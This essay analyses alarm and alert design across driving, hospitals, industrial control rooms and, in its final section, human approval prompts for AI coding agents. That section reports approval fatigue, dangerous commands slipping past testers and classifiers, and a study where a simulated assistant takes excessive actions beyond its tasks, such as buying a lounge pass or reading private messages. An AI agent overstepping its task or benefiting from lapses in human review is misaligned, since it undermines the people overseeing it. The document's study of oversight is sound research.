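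Suppose a system predicts the gap between two cars when their paths cross. On average, the predicted gap is 10 meters smaller for dangerous cars than for harmless ones. Five seconds ahead, the prediction error has a standard deviation of 2.5 meters, so sensitivity (d′) is 10/2.5, or 4. Ten seconds ahead, the other driver has more time to brake or turn, and the standard deviation is 5 meters, which halves d′ to 2. The table shows what happens if the system must still catch 95% of dangerous cars and one car in 100 is dangerous.

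| Alert comes | d′ | False-alarm rate (F) | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds ahead | 4 | 0.9% | 51% |
| 10 seconds ahead | 2 | 36% | 2.6% |

Liang and colleagues cite Huang and Pitts's warning that drivers may mistake an early takeover request for a false alarm. A driver who looks up from a book and sees an empty road has little reason to hurry.

The collision experiment allows a rough estimate of how many early warnings drivers can ignore before a late system works better. Suppose drivers who heed an early warning crash in 8.8% of events, and those who ignore it crash in 45.5%, like drivers with no warning. Drivers with the late system crashed in 22.5% of events, so the early system prevents more collisions as long as drivers heed at least 63% of its warnings. If the cry-wolf effect pushed the share below that, the late system would prevent more, provided drivers kept responding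 to it as they did in the simulator.

One compromise is to delay the alert until an attentive driver would already have acted. The University of Michigan's *How to warn of impending crashes without annoying drivers?* describes how researchers asked people to brake at the last moment, using normal or hard pressure. They used the results to calculate a warning time at which most attentive drivers would already be braking but a distracted one could still avoid a collision. Attentive drivers would then hear few unnecessary warnings.

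A car that tracks where the driver is looking could warn distracted drivers earlier. The Volpe Center, a US transportation research center, describes this kind of adaptive warning and cites a study of 100 cars in which 13 of 14 collisions with a vehicle ahead involved a driver who was not paying attention to the road. The exact share is uncertain with so few collisions, but the result suggests that attentive drivers have little need of early warnings.

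### What an interruption costs

Even a correct alert can do harm by interrupting other work. After an interruption, people need time to remember what they were doing and what comes next. Psychologists call the time between the end of an interruption and the first action on the original task the resumption lag. These lags can add up over a shift, but the more serious problem is that people sometimes resume in the wrong place.

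*Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014) reports an experiment in which participants repeated a sequence of steps on a computer and had to remember their place in it. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds, about as long as a single step, doubled the rate of sequence errors on the next step, and interruptions of 4.4 seconds tripled it. Other errors did not increase, which suggests that people had lost their place but could still do each step properly.

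If a technician normally makes a sequence error on 1% of steps and interruptions raise that to 3%, every 50 interruptions would cause one extra error. That error might require a few seconds of retyping or leave a valve open. A checklist that shows the last completed step should reduce the risk, because the technician would no longer depend on memory.

How much an interruption disrupts people also depends on when it comes. A person in the middle of a calculation is holding several things in mind, but can let most of them go after writing down the answer. Bailey and Konstan tested this with 50 people in 2006. When a second task interrupted the main one, people took 3% to 27% longer on the main task, made twice as many errors and reported 31% to 106% more annoyance than when the same second task came between main tasks.

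In 2008 Iqbal and Bailey tested a system that held notifications until it detected a break in the user's work. People were less frustrated and reacted faster than when notifications appeared immediately. But if the problem is urgent, a faster reaction does not make up for a long wait before the notification appears.

### When to hold an alert until a break

A system should defer an alert to the next break if the expected extra harm from the delay is less than the interruption cost it saves. With p as the probability that the problem is real, the rule is to wait if:

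p × extra harm from waiting < cost of interrupting now − cost of interrupting at the break

Suppose a technician is three minutes from the end of a valve procedure. An interruption now would add half a minute of resumption lag and a 2% chance of a mistake that takes 100 minutes to fix. The expected delay is 0.5 + 2, or 2.5 minutes. An interruption at the end of the procedure would cause almost no delay.

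An alert now indicates that a filter may be clogging, and there is a 40% chance that it is. If so, each minute of delay adds half a minute of cleaning. Waiting three minutes therefore adds an expected 0.4 × 3 × 0.5, or 0.6 minutes, of cleaning. That is less than 2.5 minutes, so the alert should wait.

A second alert indicates that a pump bearing may be overheating, with a 10% chance that the problem is real. If it is, a three-minute delay raises the chance that the pump seizes by 50 percentage points, and a seized pump takes 600 minutes to repair. The expected harm from the delay is 0.1 × 0.5 × 600, or 30 minutes, so the system should interrupt the technician immediately, even if the chance of a real problem were only 1%.

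In many cases, delaying an alert is harmless up to a certain point, after which it does a lot of harm. If a pump will seize in ten minutes and slow operators need four minutes to respond, the alert can wait up to six minutes for a break in the operator's work. After that, the system has to interrupt. Every deferred alert needs a deadline like this, because the expected break may not come.

The system could also show the alert immediately and let the operator decide when to deal with it. Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, found that operators who put off an alert may fail to return to it in time. They analyzed data from 45 students who steered five simulated drones around hazards while searching photographs for objects. For one group, a hazard flashed as soon as a drone's path crossed it, about 41 seconds before possible damage. For the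 other, it flashed only when a program that tracked eye movements predicted that the student would not respond in time, about 27 seconds beforehand.

Students given the early cue looked at the problem and then turned to something else about 12 times on average, compared with 5 for students given the later cue. Drones in the early group were more often damaged because the student had seen the problem, put it off and not come back in time. Students in the later group tended more often not to notice the problem at all, though that difference was only marginally significant. The amount of damage did not differ significantly between the groups.

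The later cue also appeared only for students who seemed likely to miss the problem, so the experiment did not vary timing alone. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest that more than one cue may help. An early cue could let the operator plan, and a second could follow if the operator had not acted by the deadline. Giving the second cue only to those who still need it would add fewer interruptions than repeating every alert.

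### AI assistants that choose when to interrupt

Timing is also a problem for AI assistants that offer help without being asked. In 2025 Pu and colleagues tested such an assistant with 18 programmers. The programmers worked more efficiently than with an assistant that only answered requests, but the unrequested help disrupted their work. The disruption was smaller when the screen showed the assistant's presence and the context of its help.

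In a 2026 field study, Kuo and colleagues followed 15 professional developers for five days as an AI assistant suggested improvements to their code. The developers engaged with 52% of suggestions that came at boundaries in their work, such as just after saving a finished change to the project. They dismissed 62% of suggestions that came in the middle of a task, such as just after declining an edit. Someone who has just declined an edit may not want another suggestion regardless of when it comes, so timing may explain only part of the difference.

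These results support waiting for a break to suggest better code, because the suggestion loses little value in a few minutes. They provide less guidance for an assistant that has found a serious error in a program that is about to run. An assistant that learns only from which messages people accept could learn to hold back unwelcome but important ones, because a dismissal does not show how much harm delaying the message would have done.

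### A ten-second delay for remote operators

Delaying an alert can also filter out problems that resolve without help. Automated vehicles often stop for a few seconds at traffic lights or behind other cars, so alerting the operator to every stop would produce many alerts to dismiss. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, tested an alert that appeared only after a vehicle had been stationary for ten seconds.

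Twenty-four people watched videos from simulated fleets of three, five, seven and nine vehicles, for 15 minutes each, and decided which stopped vehicles needed help from a remote driver. A timer showed how long each vehicle had been stationary, and a text message gave the reason. After ten seconds, the border of the video turned amber to show that the vehicle had stopped but would probably move again. The average stop lasted about 20 seconds, and about 68% of stops triggered the color change.

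In each session, the researchers removed the amber alert from one vehicle's final stop, which lasted much longer than ten seconds. Participants intervened significantly more often without the alert, both when no help was needed (p = 0.002) and when the situation was meant to prompt an intervention (p = 0.004). The researchers had expected them to miss more vehicles that needed help. The alert therefore prevented some needless interventions, but also some that may have been necessary.

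Bogg and Birrell think the amber border reassured people that the system had registered the stop. This is plausible, but participants had learned to expect amber after ten seconds, so they may also have taken its absence as a sign that something was wrong with the vehicle. The stops without an alert always came last, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the alert from the effect of time spent watching.

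The timer was always on the screen, so the experiment did not test its effect separately. Participants said it was useful, but they were more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still (r = 0.83), and the timer may have encouraged some of those interventions. The text message had the most influence on whether participants intervened. They did so 92% of the time when the vehicle sent a request for help and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not.

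More than half of the needless interventions (53.7%) happened while passengers were getting in or out. These stops lasted 45 seconds on average, so about 35 seconds remained after the border turned amber. Participants asked for updates on the passengers, which would have told them whether the stop was going normally. Workload may matter too. According to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), the main paper on the experiment, people who watched only three vehicles tended to intervene needlessly, and monitoring worked best with five to seven.

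A fixed delay is dangerous because it uses up lead time. Suppose a vehicle stops on a railway crossing 30 seconds before a train arrives. The operator needs five seconds to notice and understand the problem, and a remote driver needs another 15 to connect and move the vehicle. An immediate alert would leave ten seconds to spare, and a ten-second delay would use all of them. An amber border could delay the operator further if it means the vehicle will probably move again. A system that checked each stop against a map could alert the operator immediately when a vehicle stops on a crossing and still wait ten seconds at traffic lights and passenger stops.

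## Alarm overload in hospitals and control rooms

Hospital nurses hear alarms, usually uncoordinated, from heart monitors, ventilators, infusion pumps and beds, whereas Bogg and Birrell's participants received one kind of alert from one system. *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* (McFarlane, Doig et al., 2018) reports that US acute-care wards use more than 20 kinds of device that generate alarms.

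When every device is set cautiously, needless alarms add up quickly. Suppose a nurse has five patients, each patient has six measurements with an alarm, and each alarm sounds needlessly once every five hours. That rate seems acceptable for one alarm that could catch a failing heart, but with 30 alarms the nurse hears six needless ones an hour. The threshold formula accounts for only one detector's errors at a time, so a ward can have far too many alarms even if every manufacturer chooses a sensible threshold.

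### Counting alarms

McFarlane and colleagues cite earlier studies that found 96 to 350 alarms per bed per day, and that 80% to 99.4% of alarms were either false or needed no action. Newer counts are similar. *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* found about 123 alarms per bed per day in two ordinary intensive care units, and 142 and 157 in two units set up for the pandemic. At 123 alarms per bed per day, a nurse with two beds would get about ten alarms an hour.

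Reported alarm rates depend heavily on what researchers count. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites 950 to 987 alarm events per patient per day, or about 40 an hour. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* counts at most one alarm per bed in each eight-hour block, so a bed can have no more than three a day, however often the patient's score crosses the threshold.

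The share of needless alarms also depends on the definition. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for medical devices, treats an alarm as actionable if someone must intervene within a certain time to prevent or counteract a patient's deterioration. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that less than 23% of intensive care alarms are actionable. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* gives a non-actionable share of 72% to 99% in earlier studies and up to 94% in newer reviews. In the count of about 40 alarms an hour, only 15.3% were false. Most of the rest were valid, but a valid alarm may need no action, for example when a patient's oxygen level dips and recovers before anyone reaches the bed.

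The causes of alarm overload differ between departments. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* analyzed about 396,000 alarms from three Swedish hospitals in October and November 2023. Nurses there received between 10 and 18 alarms an hour, and 85% of the alarms were technical, meaning they signaled an equipment problem such as a loose sensor. In the ordinary intensive care units, only about 4% were technical. An emergency department like the Swedish ones could probably remove most of its alarms by using sensors that stay attached, while an intensive care unit would have to look mainly at its alarm limits for heart rate, oxygen and blood pressure.

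### Why slower responses are hard to interpret

Many hospital studies attribute slow responses to alarm fatigue, in which staff pay less attention to alarms after many that needed no action. Bonafide and colleagues published the best-known evidence in 2015, using video recordings of 36 nurses in a children's hospital. In both intensive care and an ordinary ward, nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when the same patient had set off more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours.

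In the Swedish data, staff also responded more slowly when there were more alarms. They confirmed level 1 clinical alarms after a median of 11 seconds and level 2 alarms, which were apparently less urgent, after 132 seconds. Confirming a level 1 alarm took one second longer for every 128 additional alarms an hour, while confirming a level 2 alarm took one second longer for about every 5. Technical alarms alone rose from about 100 an hour at five in the morning to 350 in the afternoon. By these estimates, an increase of 250 alarms an hour would be associated with a delay of about 2 seconds for level 1 alarms and 52 seconds for level 2.

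Such delays can occur without any loss of attention. Suppose a nurse only checks alarms, in the order they arrive, and each check takes one minute. If 20 alarms an hour arrive at random, an alarm waits about 15 seconds on average while the nurse finishes earlier checks. At 40 an hour, it waits about a minute, four times as long. Real nurses also have medicines to give and patients to examine, which makes the queue longer. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* cites an estimate that responding to alarms takes up 35% of an intensive care nurse's working time.

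A slow response can also be the right decision. A nurse who has found the same loose sensor four times in an hour has good reason to finish giving another patient a drug before checking the fifth alarm. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* notes that nurses with several patients often have to choose between alarms that sound at the same time. Response times alone can't show whether a nurse chose to wait or no longer notices the sound.

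Patients who set off many alarms may also differ in other ways. A restless child who keeps pulling off a sensor may be recovering well, and the nurse may know it. In that case, the child's condition explains both the frequent alarms and the nurse's slow response.

Busy staff putting urgent alarms first would explain the Swedish pattern better than a general dulling of attention, which should also have noticeably slowed responses to level 1 alarms. But fatigue could affect less urgent alarms more, so the pattern does not rule it out. To isolate fatigue, researchers would have to vary the number of needless alarms at random, keep the nurses' other work the same, and measure responses to an identical serious alarm. They would also need to find out whether slow nurses had noticed the alarm and decided to wait. Laboratory evidence for the cry-wolf effect makes some fatigue likely in hospitals,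 but the observational studies cannot show how much of the delay it causes.

### A watch for sorting alarms

McFarlane and colleagues argue that the number of alarms matters less than the effort of checking each one. They estimate that a nurse with five patients gets about 20 alarms an hour, so spending a minute on each would take a third of the nurse's time. They built a smartwatch application that vibrates at each alarm and shows the patient, the room, the alarm message and four vital signs, so the nurse can judge the alarm without walking to the bed. Observers estimated that nurses took two or three seconds to judge an alarm this way.

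The researchers tested the watch with 16 nurses in a simulated 20-bed ward, with mannequins as patients and actors as relatives. Each nurse looked after five patients for two 90-minute periods, one with the watch and one with only the bedside devices. Half of the nurses started with the watch. In each period, a nurse received 30 alarms, three of which required action, and five calls from patients.

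With the watch, the median time to reach the bedside after an important alarm fell 60%, from 8.12 minutes to 3.27. McFarlane and colleagues call this 148% faster because they divide the time saved by the shorter time. Twelve nurses were faster on average with the watch and four were slower.

Three of those four had been among the four fastest nurses without the watch. McFarlane and colleagues suggest that it disrupted their well-developed ways of working. Chance may be a better explanation, since each nurse's average came from only three alarms. A nurse who happened to be near the right beds in one part would probably be less lucky in the other.

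The published times for each nurse also show that the benefit came mostly from the first part of the experiment. Each cell in the table gives the average time eight nurses took to respond to an important alarm.

| | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Without the watch | 15.9 minutes | 6.7 minutes |
| With the watch | 5.2 minutes | 4.5 minutes |

The watch made a difference of almost 11 minutes in the first part and about 2 minutes in the second. The nurses may have needed it less once they were used to the simulated ward, or the important alarms in the second part may have been easier to notice. Groups of eight are too small to show which explanation is right. But nurses in a real hospital already know their ward, so their gain may be closer to 2 minutes.

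The watch may have helped mainly by notifying nurses wherever they were, rather than by helping them sort alarms. Without it, a nurse could easily be out of earshot. Nurses with the watch also reached the bedside sooner for alarms that needed no action, after a median of 1.58 minutes instead of 3.62. If they had mainly used the watch to identify needless alarms, they could have postponed those visits. A plain pager might have provided much of the same benefit, and McFarlane and colleagues recommend testing the watch against pagers and phones.

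The researchers found no significant harm to the nurses' other work, though a study of 16 people could miss a moderate effect. *The impact of head-worn displays on strategic alarm management* (2019) offers some support for the general idea. People with a head-worn display answered questions about the processes they were monitoring 18.9% more accurately than people with only alarms, but the difference was significant in only two of three sessions.

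McFarlane and colleagues disclosed that three of the watch study's six authors had commercial ties. McFarlane worked in the patient-monitoring business of Royal Philips, and two others belonged to the company Applied Medical Visualizations. The US Department of Defense paid for the project, and the Naval Research Laboratory, which managed it, employed a fourth author. The experiment was randomized and the paper includes every nurse's times, so readers can check the main result. Still, a test by researchers without these ties, on a ward with real patients, would be much stronger evidence.

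### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

One fault in an industrial plant can set off hundreds of alarms, which engineers call an alarm flood. If a valve sticks shut, the level behind it rises, the flow beyond it falls, pressures change and pumps stop. Each change correctly sets off its own alarm.

On July 24, 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, after a thunderstorm had disturbed the plant that morning. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), investigated. Its *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes a barrage of alarms that lasted for the five hours before the explosion. In the final 11 minutes, according to the investigation, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

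The control system indicated that a control valve was open when it was shut, so the operators did not discover the problem. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel with no way out until it overflowed into the pipes leading to the refinery's flare. A pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* adds that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

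HSE lists the excessive number of alarms as one of several causes, along with inadequate maintenance, plant modifications the company made without assessing the consequences, and control panel graphics that gave no overview of the process. The operators might have found the fault despite the alarms if they had had a correct valve reading, or a display comparing how much liquid entered and left each vessel. The alarms made the fault harder to diagnose, since an operator with 2.4 seconds for each alarm has no time to work out what they have in common.

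Operators at Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia, which exploded in 1998, received 300 to 400 alarms on a normal day and routinely ignored them, according to HPOG's *Alarm handling*. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* says investigators of one incident there counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, about 12 a minute.

### Limits for control rooms

The best-known guide to industrial alarms is EEMUA 191, which an association of equipment users first published in 1999. PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that the fourth edition adds material on remote sites. The international standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 are aligned with the guide, according to EEMUA. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) brings their main limits together:

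| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

The target for the average assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process respond. A nurse can often deal with an alarm in seconds, so it is unfair to judge a hospital by the same target. The Swedish nurses with 18 alarms an hour, or three every ten minutes, would have a poor alarm system by that standard. The IChemE Safety Centre notes that other industries need to adjust the limits to their own work.

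An average is also a poor measure of alarm load in an emergency. An operator could receive 60 alarms in ten minutes and 12 more during the rest of a 12-hour shift, and the average would still be one every ten minutes. The limits on peaks and floods are meant to catch such cases. A flood begins when more than ten alarms occur in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Under the 1% target, a console can be in flood for about 14 minutes a day.

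The peak limit cannot be justified in the same way as the average. If every alarm took ten minutes to resolve, ten alarms in ten minutes would create 100 minutes of work, so even a plant that meets the limit needs to show operators which alarms to deal with first. The standards recommend giving about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. In a flood of 100 alarms with that mix, the operator could start with the five high-priority ones. The Norwegian guideline *Principles for alarm systems design* also requires a separate set of "key alarms", which must include every important safety alarm and stay usable during an overload.

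In the last 11 minutes at Milford Haven, each operator received alarms at a rate of about 125 every ten minutes, more than 12 times the peak limit. No operator could have kept up with that rate by working faster.

These limits apply to the number of alarms, and the IChemE Safety Centre's list has no target for missed problems. A plant could meet every limit by deleting alarms that its operators need. HSE's principles provide some protection against this by requiring every alarm to have a defined response and to come early enough for the operator to carry it out. A company can review what the operator should do about each alarm, and any signal that requires no action does not need to be an alarm.

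### Removing and delaying hospital alarms

A trial of reducing alarms should measure both how many alarms it eliminates and how many serious events staff then miss. But only half of the studies reviewed in *Crying wolf, alarm safety and management in paediatrics* (Cole, Roderick and Cheema, 2024) tested any intervention.

In 2014 Whalen and colleagues described a pilot project in which a cardiac ward at Boston Medical Center removed a class of heart-rate warnings that reset themselves, kept the more serious alarms, and let nurses adjust the limits to the patient. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000. The researchers reported no adverse events from missed cardiac problems.

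That is encouraging, but a short pilot on one ward can't rule out a small increase in misses. If 20 life-threatening events had occurred and staff had caught all of them, the true miss rate could still have been as high as 14%. The project also compared one ward before and after the change, so other changes could have affected the results.

Hospitals could also delay alarms, as Bogg and Birrell did for stopped vehicles. In 2009 Görges and colleagues used recordings from an intensive care unit to calculate that a 19-second delay would have removed 67% of ineffective or ignored alarms. They did not try the delay on patients, so they could not measure whether later responses would cause harm.

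There may be even more room to delay newborns' oxygen alarms. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* recorded 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have silenced those and left about 73,500. But the study did not test such a delay or measure what staff would have missed. Some alarms may have been short because a nurse acted quickly, and a series of short drops in oxygen could itself be a warning.

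The right delay also depends on how bad the reading is. No fixed delay is suitable for a stopped heart, but a monitor could wait 30 seconds when oxygen is just below the limit and sound at once when it is far below. The cumulative-sum detector works in a similar way.

Comparisons between alarm systems are fairer when either the share of events detected or the number of alarms is the same for each system. Otherwise, a system may have fewer alarms only because its threshold is stricter. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* uses both approaches, comparing the number of alarms in the first case and detection in the second.

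Hospitals can also train staff instead of changing the alarms. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and 46.9% afterward, still less than half. The study counted silencing an alarm without investigating its cause as ineffective, which would include cases where the nurse had good reason to silence it.

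### Tailoring alarms to the state of a plant

Efforts to reduce alarm overload in control rooms usually begin with alarms that repeat often and needlessly. These can be dangerous as well as annoying. Stanton's *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* cites a 1984 observation that operators tend to acknowledge an oscillating alarm before finding its source, so a dangerous condition can develop unnoticed.

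Other alarms matter only when the plant is in certain states. When operators stop a pump on purpose, a low-flow alarm downstream gives them no new information, and software can suppress it until the pump restarts. Operators can also "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time. The time limit matters because the operator may forget about the alarm, or another operator may take over the console.

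According to the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016), meeting EEMUA 191 may require a company to cut its alarms tenfold, and companies struggle to do this while keeping operators aware of the plant's state. Stanton reports that alarm reduction in control rooms was less successful than expected, apparently because it deprived operators of information. A message that a tank has filled may need no response but still help an operator understand the next alarm. Moving such messages to a log or an overview display would keep the information without interrupting the operator, although it could add to the clutter in the log or display.

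None of these industrial sources gives a measured effect on missed problems. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends estimating the benefit of proposed changes by applying them to the past month or year of alarm records. A plant could also look for harm this way, by applying the changes to records of earlier upsets and checking whether the alarms operators needed would still have sounded, and early enough.

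## When AI agents ask people to approve their actions

Programmers who use AI coding agents face an unusual kind of alert, because the agent stops and waits for their answer. A coding agent edits files and runs commands on the programmer's computer. Before certain actions, such as running a command that deletes a folder, it shows the proposed action in an approval prompt, and the programmer allows or refuses it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally worked this way by default. According to Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, it could read a project freely but had to ask before changing code or systems. Users could also give it standing permission for routine tasks.

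An agent waits for approval before it acts, so the prompt cannot come too late in the way a takeover request can. But neglecting an approval prompt is more dangerous than neglecting many kinds of alarm. An alarm keeps sounding if a tired nurse ignores it, but a tired programmer has to answer the prompt before work can continue. Approving is the quickest way to do that, so approval fatigue lets the action go ahead.

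### Why most prompts are needless

Agents usually ask for approval because an action is of a certain type, whether or not there is any sign of danger. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works freely inside a sandbox (a restricted area of the computer) and by default asks before doing anything outside it. Many of these requests are for routine actions, such as fetching a web page. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex's use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 720 went outside the sandbox and would normally have required a person's approval. An automated reviewer denied seven of the 720.

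If those seven were the only actions that deserved refusal, the base rate was 0.07% and the predictive value of a prompt was about 1%. These figures are rough because the reviewer may have missed some dangerous actions.

Such prompts are common in other products. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that four relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. In ChatGPT's chat mode, they found no way to approve the actions in advance.

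### The 1,053-tester study

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people catch a dangerous command among routine ones. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

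The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which an automated classifier decides whether each action can go ahead. It blocked 89% of them. The published counts give the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
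| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The middle column shows how much a person would add as a second check. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. The testers and the classifier seem to have had trouble with some of the same commands.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline looks like approval fatigue, or a vigilance decrement, but it explains few of the misses. If all the testers had refused dangerous commands at the early rate throughout, they would have stopped about 179, 36 more than they did, and would still have missed 874. The later rate matters more for programmers who see hundreds of prompts a day.

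The decline may also reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic did not report how it chose the position of the dangerous prompt, or whether it assigned session length at random. Suppose 80% of testers were careful and caught 20% of dangerous commands, while the rest clicked through quickly and caught 5%. The early rate would be 17%, and if only the quick clickers got through 50 prompts, the late rate would be 5%, even though nobody's attention had changed.

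### What the missing false-alarm rate hides

Anthropic also did not report how often the testers refused safe commands. Without that rate, it is unclear whether the testers could not recognize danger or were reluctant to refuse. The table shows three possibilities consistent with a hit rate of 13.6%.

| Safe commands refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.48 | 1.84 |
| 3% | 0.78 | 1.49 |
| 13.6% | 0 | 1.10 |

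Testers in the first row can recognize danger fairly well but are very reluctant to refuse, while those in the last row cannot recognize it at all. A third explanation is that most testers did not read the prompt. If those who read it always refused and the others always approved, about 14% read it. This may be the most natural explanation if the commands were as obviously dangerous as Anthropic describes.

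*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports a similarly ambiguous result. In 14 of 16 tasks, people who supervised an agent as it used websites were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs, partly because they ended tasks whenever the agent did something unexpected.

The classifier probably does better because it distinguishes dangerous actions from safe ones more accurately than the testers do, not only because its policy is stricter. In an earlier test, described below, it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. Even testers with the d′ of 1.48 in the first row would have had to refuse about 40% of safe commands to catch 89% of dangerous ones.

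Other features of the study make the size of the gap uncertain. Anthropic was evaluating its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer fewer prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Only a very large difference in care would close a gap of 75 percentage points, but the 13.6% figure is not a reliable estimate for programmers at work.

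### Approving prompts and rejecting plans

Anthropic reports that, in ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. The company suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex and look at plans more closely.

An approval rate of 97% is not good evidence of inattention. If 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous and should be refused, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of all prompts. Someone who refuses 3% at random without reading has a lower approval rate, 97%, but lets through nearly all of the dangerous ones.

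Plans may also deserve rejection much more often than commands do. A programmer may reject a safe plan because it solves the wrong problem or takes an inconvenient approach. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users objected or asked for corrections after roughly 46% of their requests to an agent. A 39% rejection rate for plans is about what one would expect from people who object that often.

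In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. When asked why they intervened, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

The gap may also exist because plans are rarer than prompts, come before the work starts instead of interrupting it, and are usually in ordinary language. To find out how much attention people give to plans and commands, researchers could plant equally serious problems in both at the same rate and compare how many of them people catch in each.

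*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers oversee agents partly by planning with them and setting limits beforehand. Even if people paid closer attention to plans, they would still need to check commands, because a sensible plan to tidy up a project can lead to a command that deletes the wrong folder.

### What programmers report about their own habits

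Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. Most (76.6%) said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. If that is accurate, an average over all requests understates the attention that risky ones get. But few testers in Anthropic's study refused the commands they were shown, even though those commands were dangerous.

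Reviewing an agent's code carefully does not seem to make developers careful about approving its actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. Reviewing the code later would not reveal every problem with an action, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished program.

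Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about such problems probably does not make people careless, but these figures give little reason to expect that telling people about incidents will make them more careful.

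Many users avoid approval prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any code in a given programming language, and such code can do almost anything.

As people gain experience with AI agents, they may move from approving actions to watching the agent and interrupting it when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift towards active monitoring. Such monitoring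 can work when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but it is little help against a deletion that takes half a second.

### Whether fewer prompts get more attention

If people neglect prompts because there are too many, removing the needless ones should improve their decisions about the rest. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides some evidence on this and counts both kinds of error. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assigned tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

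People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones (d′ = 1.81, c = 0.66). They did much better than Anthropic's testers, but their job was easier. They made only 18 decisions, the prompts described each action in everyday language, and 39% of the prompts should have been refused. Some of their misses were also debatable. For instance, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers might welcome.

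For a second group, an AI model let eight of the required actions run and asked participants to approve the other ten. Those ten included all seven excessive actions, so the share of prompts that concerned an excessive action rose from 39% to 70%. This group blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, slightly fewer than the first group, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data. They chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw 10.9 prompts on average but blocked excessive actions at a rate about 20 percentage points lower than the first group. When a rule prompted them to review an excessive action, they approved it two thirds of the time. Yan added people to this group after random assignment ended, so part of the difference may come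 from who took part.

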